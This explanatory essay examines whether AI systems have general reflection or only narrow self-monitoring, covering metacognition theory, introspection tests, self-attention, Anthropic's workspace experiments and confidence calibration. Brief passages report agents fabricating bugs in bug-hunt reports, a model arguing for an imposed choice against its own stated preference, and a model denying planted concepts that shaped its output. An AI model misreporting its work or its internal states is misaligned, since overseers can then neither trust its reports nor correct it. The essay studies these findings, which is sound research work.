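# Do current AI systems have a general capacity for reflection, or only narrow forms of self-monitoring?

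## What is reflection, and what would make it general?

To reflect is to examine one's own thinking or conduct, judge it, and change how one thinks or acts afterwards. Psychologists have studied much of this since the 1960s, mostly as metacognition. Computer scientists have borrowed both words for at least four different things: self-attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another; language models' rating and revision of their own answers; meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a program to adapt quickly to new tasks; and systems that rewrite their own code or instructions. Whether any of these counts as reflection depends on what reflection requires.

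A chess teacher is playing a pupil when she has a feeling that she has miscounted an exchange of pieces, so she counts again before she moves. Later that week she thinks back over the month's games and sees that the pupil keeps losing won endgames. She admits to herself that she has spent most lessons on openings because she likes them, and she changes the lessons. She may also wonder whether she is trying to produce a tournament player or a child who enjoys chess, and her answer might change the lessons again.

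The feeling of having miscounted is monitoring, an assessment of her own thinking. The recount is control, because she uses that assessment to change what she does next. Both are over in a minute and don't affect how she approaches chess or teaching in general. Her later thoughts are about her methods, and then about her aims. A printer that detects a paper jam and stops has a crude version of monitoring and control, but it doesn't reconsider how it prints.

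### Monitoring and control

In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed experimentally that people who cannot recall something can still judge fairly reliably whether they will remember it. John Flavell, who studied children, coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the following decade. According to *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), he modelled the words on "metalanguage" and used "metacognition" to mean "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Today it usually means monitoring and regulating one's own cognitive processes. Introspection is a narrower term for coming to know one's own internal states by a route that depends on those states. A person can introspect without changing anything, and can also reflect on last year's conduct by reading a diary, with hardly any introspection.

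Much later work builds on *Metamemory*, in which the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level is the thinking itself, such as searching memory for a name. The meta-level contains a running model of that thinking. Monitoring carries information up to update the model, and control carries information down to start, continue or stop an activity at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. They gave the meta-level a model because of an older argument from control theory that a system cannot steer a changing process towards a goal without a model of that process.

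Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a standard for how well to learn each item, studies one, and judges whether they have learned it to that standard. They then either move on or study longer, perhaps by another method. This process can run even when the student's judgements are wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting everything right, but they later recalled only 49 per cent. Inaccurate self-assessment therefore does not by itself disqualify a machine from being reflective, since it would disqualify people too.

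Nelson and Narens did not take people's reports about their own minds at face value. They treated a person as an imperfect measuring device and studied its distortions, as an optics specialist would study those of a telescope. A language model's statements about itself call for at least as much caution, because the model learned to write from the text of people who often describe their own minds.

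Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" arrangement, in which a monitor has information about a system but no influence over it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, give the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors but cannot alter how the car drives. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, counts it as control without monitoring when a system applies one policy to all its answers, right or wrong. An example would be a chatbot that attaches the same warning to everything.

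Psychologists disagree about how much the meta-level has to contain. Proust describes one camp that counts uncertainty as metacognitive only if the thinker represents it in a judgement about their own mind, roughly "I am unsure of this". The other camp holds that a feeling that guides behaviour is enough. The second camp can point to 20-month-olds, who turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, although children do not talk about their mental states until their third year. The first camp replies that simple learning about rewards could produce much of this behaviour. Similarly, a signal inside a neural network might regulate the network's behaviour well without being a thought about its own thinking.

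Work on language models has not settled on either usage. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no clear definition. Many papers use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Others use it only for a model's assessment of its competence from its internal representations, or for its belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. So a headline that language models "have metacognition" could refer to any of several findings.

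### A design for a reflective machine

The computer scientists Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) wrote in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* that reflection was "utterly missing from current mainstream AI". They used the example of a chess teacher who thinks back over a pupil's games to argue that even chess involves more than solving chess problems. They posted the paper in April 2023, and a journal published it in 2024.

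Lewis and Sarkadi reached their verdict by going through the standard designs. In a feed-forward neural network, information passes from input to output, with no loop in which the network could consider itself. Generative adversarial networks do have a loop, since one network makes fakes and another learns to detect them, but both work at the same level. Such a pair may produce better and better fake faces without ever forming a theory of what faces are like. Older planning programs choose among possible plans, which Lewis and Sarkadi call deliberation. They don't count it as reflection because a program can weigh plans without any representation of itself or its situation.

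In place of these they sketched an agent with a separate reflective layer, in four tiers. Each tier adds something to the one before.

A Tier 1 agent has models of itself and of others, which it uses to predict what a proposed action would do and to block the action if necessary. Lewis and Sarkadi compare this check to the inner voice that Socrates described, which only held him back and never proposed anything. A Tier 2 agent also learns new models of itself from experience, as the teacher does when she discovers that she neglects endgames. A Tier 3 agent proposes several different ways forward, including ways of safely dropping the problem. It can consider whether it is stuck, whether it could learn differently, and whether another measure of success would serve its larger goals better. A Tier 4 agent can put what it already knows into a new form, for instance by turning a simulation into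 an equation, and can change how it reflects by doing so.

The scheme is useful because it puts checking an action and rethinking a goal on one scale, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about present systems. First, its verdict predates the models now in use, including those trained on long written reasoning and those that work for hours as agents. Second, Lewis and Sarkadi allow for two routes to a capacity of this kind. Engineers can build it in as a separate component, as Lewis and Sarkadi did, or it can emerge from the complexity of a system that nobody designed to have it. If current language models reflect at all, much of that capacity must have emerged. Researchers therefore can't rely on finding a separate component, and have to study the network's behaviour and internal workings.

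### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones. The lists between input and output are called hidden states, or activations. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model makes one run through the stack, called a forward pass, for each token it writes.

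The network's weights determine how a layer turns old lists into new ones. These weights are billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed when people use the model. Training has two broad phases, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Post-training turns the resulting network into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

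Many current AI systems include more than a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools and tracks progress. This matters for reflection because when a harness sends every answer back to the model with an instruction to look for errors, the model does the reviewing, but the programmer decided that it should.

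A model can draw on its past thinking in two ways: through the text it has already written, which anyone else can read, and through its hidden states, which outsiders cannot see without special access. Claims about machine introspection concern the use of hidden states.

### When a report about oneself counts as introspection

Suppose a language model writes "I am not sure about this answer", and the answer turns out to be wrong. The model may have detected something in its own processing, or it may have classed the question, say about an obscure medieval bishop, as a kind that is often answered wrongly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet before a correct self-report counts as introspection in a strong sense.

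Their first condition is privileged access, which means that the report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. They propose a strict version for language models. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot reliably do so. The medieval bishop example fails this test because anyone who reads the question could make the same guess.

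Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as hostile, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. A model could also predict its own answer by silently computing the answer and reporting it. An outsider might be unable to match that prediction, even though the model would only have done the task.

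Singh and colleagues therefore set a second condition, second-order computation, which requires an internal state to represent something about another internal state. They explain this using programming languages, where "reflection" has a technical meaning. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. For example, a shop's program that only multiplies a price by a quantity is ordinary. It would be reflective if it could also check what type of data is stored under "price" and handle it differently when it finds text instead of a number. Every language model uses its hidden states, and Singh and colleagues want to know whether any model also represents them.

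Accurate reports cannot settle that, and their example of a simple rule shows why. Write *h* for a hidden state, a list of numbers. Its norm, ‖*h*‖, is its overall size: the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers. Now imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold. Researchers can alter a hidden state by adding a vector to it, say α*v*, where *v* has norm 1 and α sets the strength. The new norm follows from

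‖*h* + α*v*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + 2α(*h*·*v*) + α²

Suppose ‖*h*‖ is 10, α is 8 and the threshold is 12. If *v* is at right angles to *h*, the middle term is zero and the norm rises to √164, about 12.8. This is above the threshold, so the rule prints its sentence, which is true. Over many such trials the rule would appear to introspect very well, though nothing in it represents "a state of mine" or "altered".

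The rule fails in other cases. If *v* points partly against *h*, so that *h*·*v* is −4, the middle term is −64 and cancels the α² of 64. The norm stays at 10 and the rule prints nothing, even though somebody has altered the state. A strange prompt that raised the norm to 13 without any such alteration would trigger a false report. Singh and colleagues recommend trials like these, in which the supposed content of a state conflicts with the cue that triggers it. They would also test whether the state responds to other relevant kinds of abnormality and whether later processing uses it as information about the model, for example to hedge an answer. After applying similar controls to two published methods, they concluded that the evidence did not yet establish introspection in language models.

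Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets a similar standard in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He requires a model's report to be accurate and grounded in the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey also excludes reports that merely translate a state into words, as when a model with an impulse to say "love" simply talks about love.

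The second condition is harder to apply. Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also intend it for one family of theories, which hold that a mind inspects its own states through further states about them. Some philosophers think that people know their own minds largely by inference, much as they know other people's, and a language model could meet that standard far more easily. A model that fails the second condition therefore lacks introspection in the strong sense, but it might still monitor itself as a toddler does.

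### Five tests

Singh and colleagues' conditions concern how a system knows about itself. The chess teacher also acted on what she knew, could have done the same in other parts of her life, and even questioned her aims. Together these give five tests for any claimed example of machine reflection.

| Test | A system passes if | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | its self-knowledge draws on internal states, and an observer with the same text could not match it | it predicts its errors from how hard the question looks |
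| Second-order representation | one of its internal states represents something about another | a large norm triggers a sentence about itself |
| Control over behaviour | what it detects about itself changes what it does next | it gives a low confidence rating and acts as if it were certain |
| Transfer across tasks | the same mechanism works on tasks and targets it did not train on | it catches its slips in arithmetic and nowhere else |
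| Scope | it can examine and revise its own methods and goals | it corrects single answers by a fixed routine |

A system can pass any one of these tests without passing the others. The printer has control over one narrow matter and none of the rest.

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026), a position paper, counts monitoring as metacognitive only when the system can use the result for later evaluation or control. Defining monitoring and control separately is more informative, because a model may have a signal of its own reliability and fail to use it when choosing an action. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) identifies this failure as the remaining problem. Better results after a pause for review are not enough to show control, because the extra computing time could have produced the improvement. The evidence has to show that a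 different self-assessment would have led to a different action.

A capacity is general if the same mechanism transfers to new tasks. A developer could train separate error detectors for arithmetic, law and chess, and from outside they would look like a single broad ability until somebody tried them on cooking. Liu and colleagues list as an open question whether metacognitive skill in language models is general or tied to particular tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in leading models, but also reports that good performance did not simply carry over from one task or model to another.

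The scope of reflection is the range of things a system can reflect on, and Lewis and Sarkadi's tiers give a scale for it. At the bottom, a system blocks a bad action. Further up, it would notice that its way of working keeps failing and replace it, and further still it would ask whether it was pursuing the right goal. A system can succeed at one level without examining or changing anything at the next. For example, a program may repeatedly rewrite its own instructions and keep whichever version scores best, while the scoring rule and the decision to search in this way remain as its designers left them.

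## Is self-attention a form of reflection?

Self-attention relates the words of a text to one another. It is the central part of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and almost every current language model uses. The name suggests a system that attends to itself. Whether it does depends on the operation's input and how later steps can use its output.

### How the operation works

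Suppose a network is processing the text "Anna hurt herself", with each word as one token. Each token has a hidden state, and a layer is about to update the state for "herself". That state is of little use for predicting what comes next until it contains something about Anna.

The layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices of learned weights to produce three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review that compares human attention with transformers, describes the values as the content, while queries and keys determine how much attention each value gets.

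To update "herself", the layer compares its query with the key of every token. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Suppose that the lists have four numbers each, and that the sums come to 4 for "Anna", 2 for "hurt" and 0 for "herself". The layer divides each sum by the square root of the list's length, here 2, which leaves scores of 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

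| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hurt | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| herself | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Without the division, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Scaling keeps one token from getting almost all the weight, which makes training more stable.

The last step mixes the values in these proportions. If the values are (1, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1) for "hurt" and (1, 1) for "herself", the mixture is (0.76, 0.33). The layer adds a transformed version of it to the hidden state for "herself". For all tokens at once, the calculation is

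softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. A model that writes text also blocks each position from later ones, so "hurt" can draw on "Anna" but not on "herself". Every layer runs many of these operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

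The "self" in self-attention refers to the sequence, because the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In cross-attention, one text draws on another, as when a translation model's English output draws on a French input. Self-attention processes the model's own reasoning in the same way as any other text.

The layer doesn't pass on its attention weights either. Later layers receive the mixture (0.76, 0.33), which other weights on other values could also have produced. A network might learn to encode which tokens it attended to, but self-attention does not do this by itself.

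### The missing loop

Lewis and Sarkadi hold that feed-forward networks do not reflect because they have no loop. They allow that something like reflection takes place when engineers fit a simpler model to a network's decisions to explain them, but this is usually done by people outside the network. A transformer has no loop inside a single forward pass either.

The best reply is that a loop is only one way for a system to work on its own earlier processing. A transformer has other ways, and one of them is its depth. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so layer 30 works on what layers 1 to 29 computed. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, compares this to a conveyor belt from which each layer takes an item, changes it and puts it back. Thirty suitable layers can do anything that a loop run thirty times can do. Gurnee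 and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a looped network is the special case in which all the layers share the same weights.

Attention lets the model use information from earlier positions in the text. The software stores the keys and values of every token, so when the model processes its 500th token, it can draw on those of the first 499. Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input. Written reasoning can therefore continue for far more steps than the network has layers, although each pass adds only one token.

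These routes have exact limits. The table shows what layer 20 of a standard 60-layer transformer can use while the model processes token 500.

| Earlier computation | Can layer 20 use it at token 500? |
|---|---|
| Layers 1–19 at token 500 | Yes, through the hidden state |
| Layers 1–19 at tokens 1–499 | Yes, through the stored keys and values |
| Layers 20–59 at tokens 1–499 | Not directly; only higher layers can, later in the same pass |
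| Layer 60 at tokens 1–499 | Only through the tokens that the software picked |
| Probabilities of tokens that the software did not pick | No, unless a lower layer encoded the same information |
| Past attention weights | No, unless a hidden state happens to encode them |
| The network's own weights | No; they do the computing, but no layer takes them as input |

Suppose that at token 300, layer 40 of a 60-layer model computes that a claim is doubtful, and the model writes nothing about it. At token 500, the first 40 layers cannot use that result. Layer 41 can retrieve it, but only 19 layers then remain to act on it. The model also cannot change the keys and values it has already stored, though it can write "that was wrong", and later tokens can draw on the correction.

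The missing loop does not make reflection impossible. But the routes do not amount to reflection, because the model also uses them to connect "herself" with "Anna". Singh and colleagues argued that, in general, using a hidden state is different from representing it. Only experiments can show what trained models do with the access they have.

### Attention diffusion

In one such experiment, *Me, Myself, and π* compared the attention of an open model, Qwen3-32B, when it answered a question with its attention when it predicted its own answer. The researchers gave the model ethical dilemmas with two options and had it respond without writing out any reasoning. In one condition it chose an option, and in the other it predicted which option it would choose after reasoning at length. The researchers converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for the two options. In the example they show,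 the scores for the two conditions separate at layer 60.

At that layer, attention from the last token was more spread out when the model was predicting itself. In one pair of runs the last token gave itself a weight of 0.059 when choosing and 0.008 when predicting. The researchers measured the spread by entropy, which rises as weights become more even. The weights in the "Anna" example have an entropy of 0.83, and three equal weights would have 1.10. Across the dilemmas, entropy was on average 0.53 higher in the prediction condition. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its figure and the rest of its argument agree on the direction.)

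The researchers then put the attention pattern from the prediction runs into the direct runs, which reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the scores. They call the spreading "attention diffusion" and suspect that it leads to a broader reading of the dilemma, closer to the one that written reasoning would give.

The transplant shows that the pattern has some causal effect, though about three-quarters of the shift must have other causes. Whether the effect involves introspection is less clear. A question that calls for a considered answer may spread the model's attention regardless of whose answer it asks for, and asking the model to predict a stranger's considered choice would help test this. Even if the effect were specific to self-prediction, it would be a change in how the model processes the dilemma and would not show that the model represents its own attention.

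### Models of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that, in addition to attention itself, the brain has a simplified model of its attention, which it uses to monitor, predict and help control that attention. For example, someone reading in a café may notice that they have been listening to the next table and return to their book. Their attention had moved before they noticed, and noticing required a representation of where it was.

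*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains why a model of attention, or attention schema, would be useful to an artificial agent. Attention strongly influences behaviour, so an agent that can predict its own attention or that of others can better predict what each will do. Earlier work had tested only whether a schema helps an agent control its own attention. The 2024 study examined the social half of the theory, where an agent has to infer what other agents are attending to. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) applies the theory to managing attention in transformers.

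In this research, the schema is added to a network that already has attention. A standard transformer has attention but no built-in schema to describe it. It might still learn something similar in training, and the Anthropic study contains some evidence on this.

### Anthropic's workspace experiments

In a study published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory. According to this theory of consciousness, most of the brain's specialised processes run separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. People can put such information into words, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it. The researchers looked for hidden states with the same properties in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

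Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words a hidden state disposes the model to say, either next or later on. For each layer ℓ they computed

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or any later one. The derivative measures how a small change in that state affects the network's final state. They averaged the derivative over a thousand prompts to remove what was peculiar to any one context. Multiplying a hidden state by *J*ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns final states into word scores, produces a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the layer's space. The "J-space" part of a hidden state is what a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce. This part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the hidden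 states.

The researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts with Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70 per cent of trials.

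To test reporting, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space part, which accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

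The model could also direct this content to some extent. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" ranked first in the J-lens at several layers. When told to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-lens. Telling the model to ignore a topic left more of it in the J-space than giving no instruction, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

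Much of the model's processing lay outside this space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Information about the language therefore guided the model's writing but was missing from its report.

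Attention carries reportable content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that did most to relay J-space content. The rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its hidden states then fell from 54 to 9 per cent, whereas switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, the model's likeliest next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent with the random heads. So a small minority of attention heads contributes to self-report. In a forum comment on the study, the interpretability researcher Pranav Viswanath described planting concepts outside the J-space of Llama-70B and finding that they affected the model even though it denied their presence.

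#### Does the workspace contain self-monitoring?

A word such as "spider" in the J-space is a thought about a spider, whereas a second-order representation would have to be about the model's own processing. Possible examples appeared during the citrus task, when the J-lens also showed "thinking", "focused" and "imagery" at earlier layers than the fruit itself. Gurnee and colleagues connect these words with attention schema theory because the words describe the act of holding something in mind. They also report that such explicit words are not typical, and that they cannot tell whether J-space content is second-order or just first-order content in a more accessible form.

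Their most suggestive result came from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the same network before post-training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model could be detecting its own lapse, but it could equally be responding to an instruction that people are known to fail at. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the failure itself to be the cause. A better test would compare trials in which the model suppressed the concept with trials in which it did not.

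In another experiment, a conflict signal had little effect on behaviour. The researchers began the model's answer with a choice that went against a preference it had expressed earlier. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for the imposed choice in 88 per cent of cases. When the imposed answer was a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

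A training experiment had a clearer effect on behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without asking. In reports on bug hunts where an agent had fabricated a bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. So content the model had learned to use in written reflections shaped its behaviour even when it wrote none. However, Anthropic chose the principles and decided what the model should reflect on.

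#### What the critics said

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the study and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the modern version of workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They regard the signs of self-monitoring as preliminary and want to know whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of what the model knows. They also note that the model lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity, which lets a thought persist and develop without new input. They think the network's depth and its re-reading of written tokens may partly make up for this.

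Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, since different representations might become available through unrelated mechanisms. A collection of separate mechanisms would be a poor basis for a general capacity to monitor oneself. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but doubts that all the finer details will hold in other models.

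The harshest criticism came from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective). Hoel calls what the J-lens finds "smeared reportability". The lens picks out whatever disposes a model to speak, so it is no surprise that the contents are reportable. Hoel adds that the researchers drew the workspace's upper boundary after seeing the data, and that an outside analysis of open models did not find the sharp division into layers that Sonnet 4.5 shows. Hoel acknowledges that this analysis was early and not an exact replication.

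The objection counts against treating the J-space as a test for consciousness, but it is weaker against the causal results. The definition of the J-lens does not guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change the total number of legs a model gives, or that replacing "Spanish" with "French" will change a model's answers while leaving its Spanish intact.

### Attention and the five tests

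Self-attention passes none of the five tests by itself. It comes closest on privileged access, because it draws on hidden states that a reader of the text cannot see. But the test requires self-knowledge, and a weighted mixture of values is not knowledge of anything about the system. Attention provides a channel for information from those states, and the experiment with the relay heads shows that models' reports about planted concepts depend on it. The same channel can support second-order representation and control, since a layer can compute something about an earlier state and later layers can act on the result. The "damn" finding may be an example of second-order representation, but the conflict signals show that such a state can arise without changing the model's behavior.

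Attention moves information in the same way whatever the text is about, but this doesn't show that self-monitoring transfers between domains. A model could use attention to monitor its arithmetic and never its legal reasoning. Attention is also limited in scope, because no layer can take the network's weights as input or change them. A model that revised its methods or aims through attention alone could therefore do so only within the text it was processing. A lasting change would need a further process that retrains the network or rewrites its instructions.

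## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong, and act on it?

Much of the research on self-monitoring in language models concerns confidence, because researchers can check a model's confidence against the accuracy of its answers. The work goes back at least to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right, and also had models estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls a match between probability and accuracy a rudimentary, implicit form of self-knowledge. To pass the tests for reflection, the confidence must also draw on the model's internal states and affect what the model does.

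### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 80 per cent of answers right when it is 80 per cent sure. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band.

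Good calibration can hide a complete lack of self-monitoring. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Confidence | 80% on every answer | 90% on 80 answers, 40% on 20 |
| Right answers at each level | 80 of 100 | 72 of 80, and 8 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence when right | 80% | 85% |
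| Average confidence when wrong | 80% | 60% |

The models are equally accurate, equally confident on average and perfectly calibrated, but only Model B tends to be less confident in its wrong answers. Someone with time to check 20 answers could find 12 of Model B's 20 mistakes by checking the 20 answers it rated at 40 per cent. Model A's ratings don't help them choose which answers to check, and 20 picked at random would contain about four mistakes.

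Model B has a property that Model A lacks, called metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 0.75.

### The M-ratio

Sensitivity tends to rise with skill at the task, so it is a poor measure of self-monitoring by itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains why.

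Suppose that a system has to call statements true or false, and picture its evidence about each statement as a point on a line. The points for true statements scatter around +1 and those for false statements around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The system answers "true" above zero and "false" below, and is right 84 per cent of the time. The distance between the two centres, here 2, is its task sensitivity, d′. Researchers can calculate it from the answers alone:

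d′ = *z*(share of true statements called true) − *z*(share of false statements called true)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It turns 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1, so d′ is about 2.

If the system is "sure" whenever a point lies more than 1 away from zero, it will be sure of 59 per cent of its right answers and 14 per cent of its wrong ones. On an easier task, with a d′ of 3, the same rule makes it sure of 74 per cent of its right answers and 9 per cent of its wrong ones. Its confidence is more informative on the easier task, although it judges itself in the same way.

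The M-ratio corrects for this. Researchers first work out meta-d′, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines as the d′ one would expect from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. They then divide it by the actual d′:

M = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. This means that its ratings don't reflect some of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings reflect information that the model did not use in its answers.

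### How researchers obtain a confidence rating

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, asking it to state a number, or asking the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. The choice of method affects the result. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for studies using token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. These ranges come from different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the method matters.

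The lower range comes from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most-used values made up at least 78 per cent of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68 per cent of questions and was right on 79 per cent of those. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0–20, every model's M-ratio rose, with GPT-5.2's going from 0.92 to 0.95. Changing the scale gives the models no new information about themselves, so part of the weakness must lie in how they convert their confidence into numbers.

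The M-ratio may also mislead here, because it requires a task with two possible answers, unlike open-ended questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" Cacioli (2026) withdrew the M-ratios published in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for this reason. Cacioli had calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1 however good the self-monitoring is. An M-ratio near 1 from token probabilities could therefore be an artefact.

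Dai and Wang also calculate d′ from confidence ratings, so their ratios have a related problem. Dividing their meta-d′ figures by their M-ratios gives a d′ close to 2 for all six models, even though the models' accuracy ranged from 68 to 81 per cent. The ratios therefore seem to correct very little for differences in accuracy. This problem affects their comparison between scales less, because it compares each model with itself.

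In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

information shared by correctness and confidence / total uncertainty about correctness

Model A in the table would score 0 and Model B about 0.21. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. The higher a model's score, the more its accuracy improved when it could skip its least confident answers, though four models is a small sample.

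Cacioli's corrections are a reason for caution about the rest of this literature. The earlier versions had also reported that confidence was more informative in less accurate models. But the automatic marker had missed 53 per cent of one model's right answers, largely because the model answered in full sentences. After correction, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

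### What the signal responds to

A model has no answer key to check itself against, so any sense that it is wrong must have another source. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked for that source in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the correct option. The researchers read this prediction from the model's hidden states with a probe, a simple formula fitted to those states.

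Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held back from the training data. But on most of these topics the predictions followed something else more closely, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / highest possible entropy)

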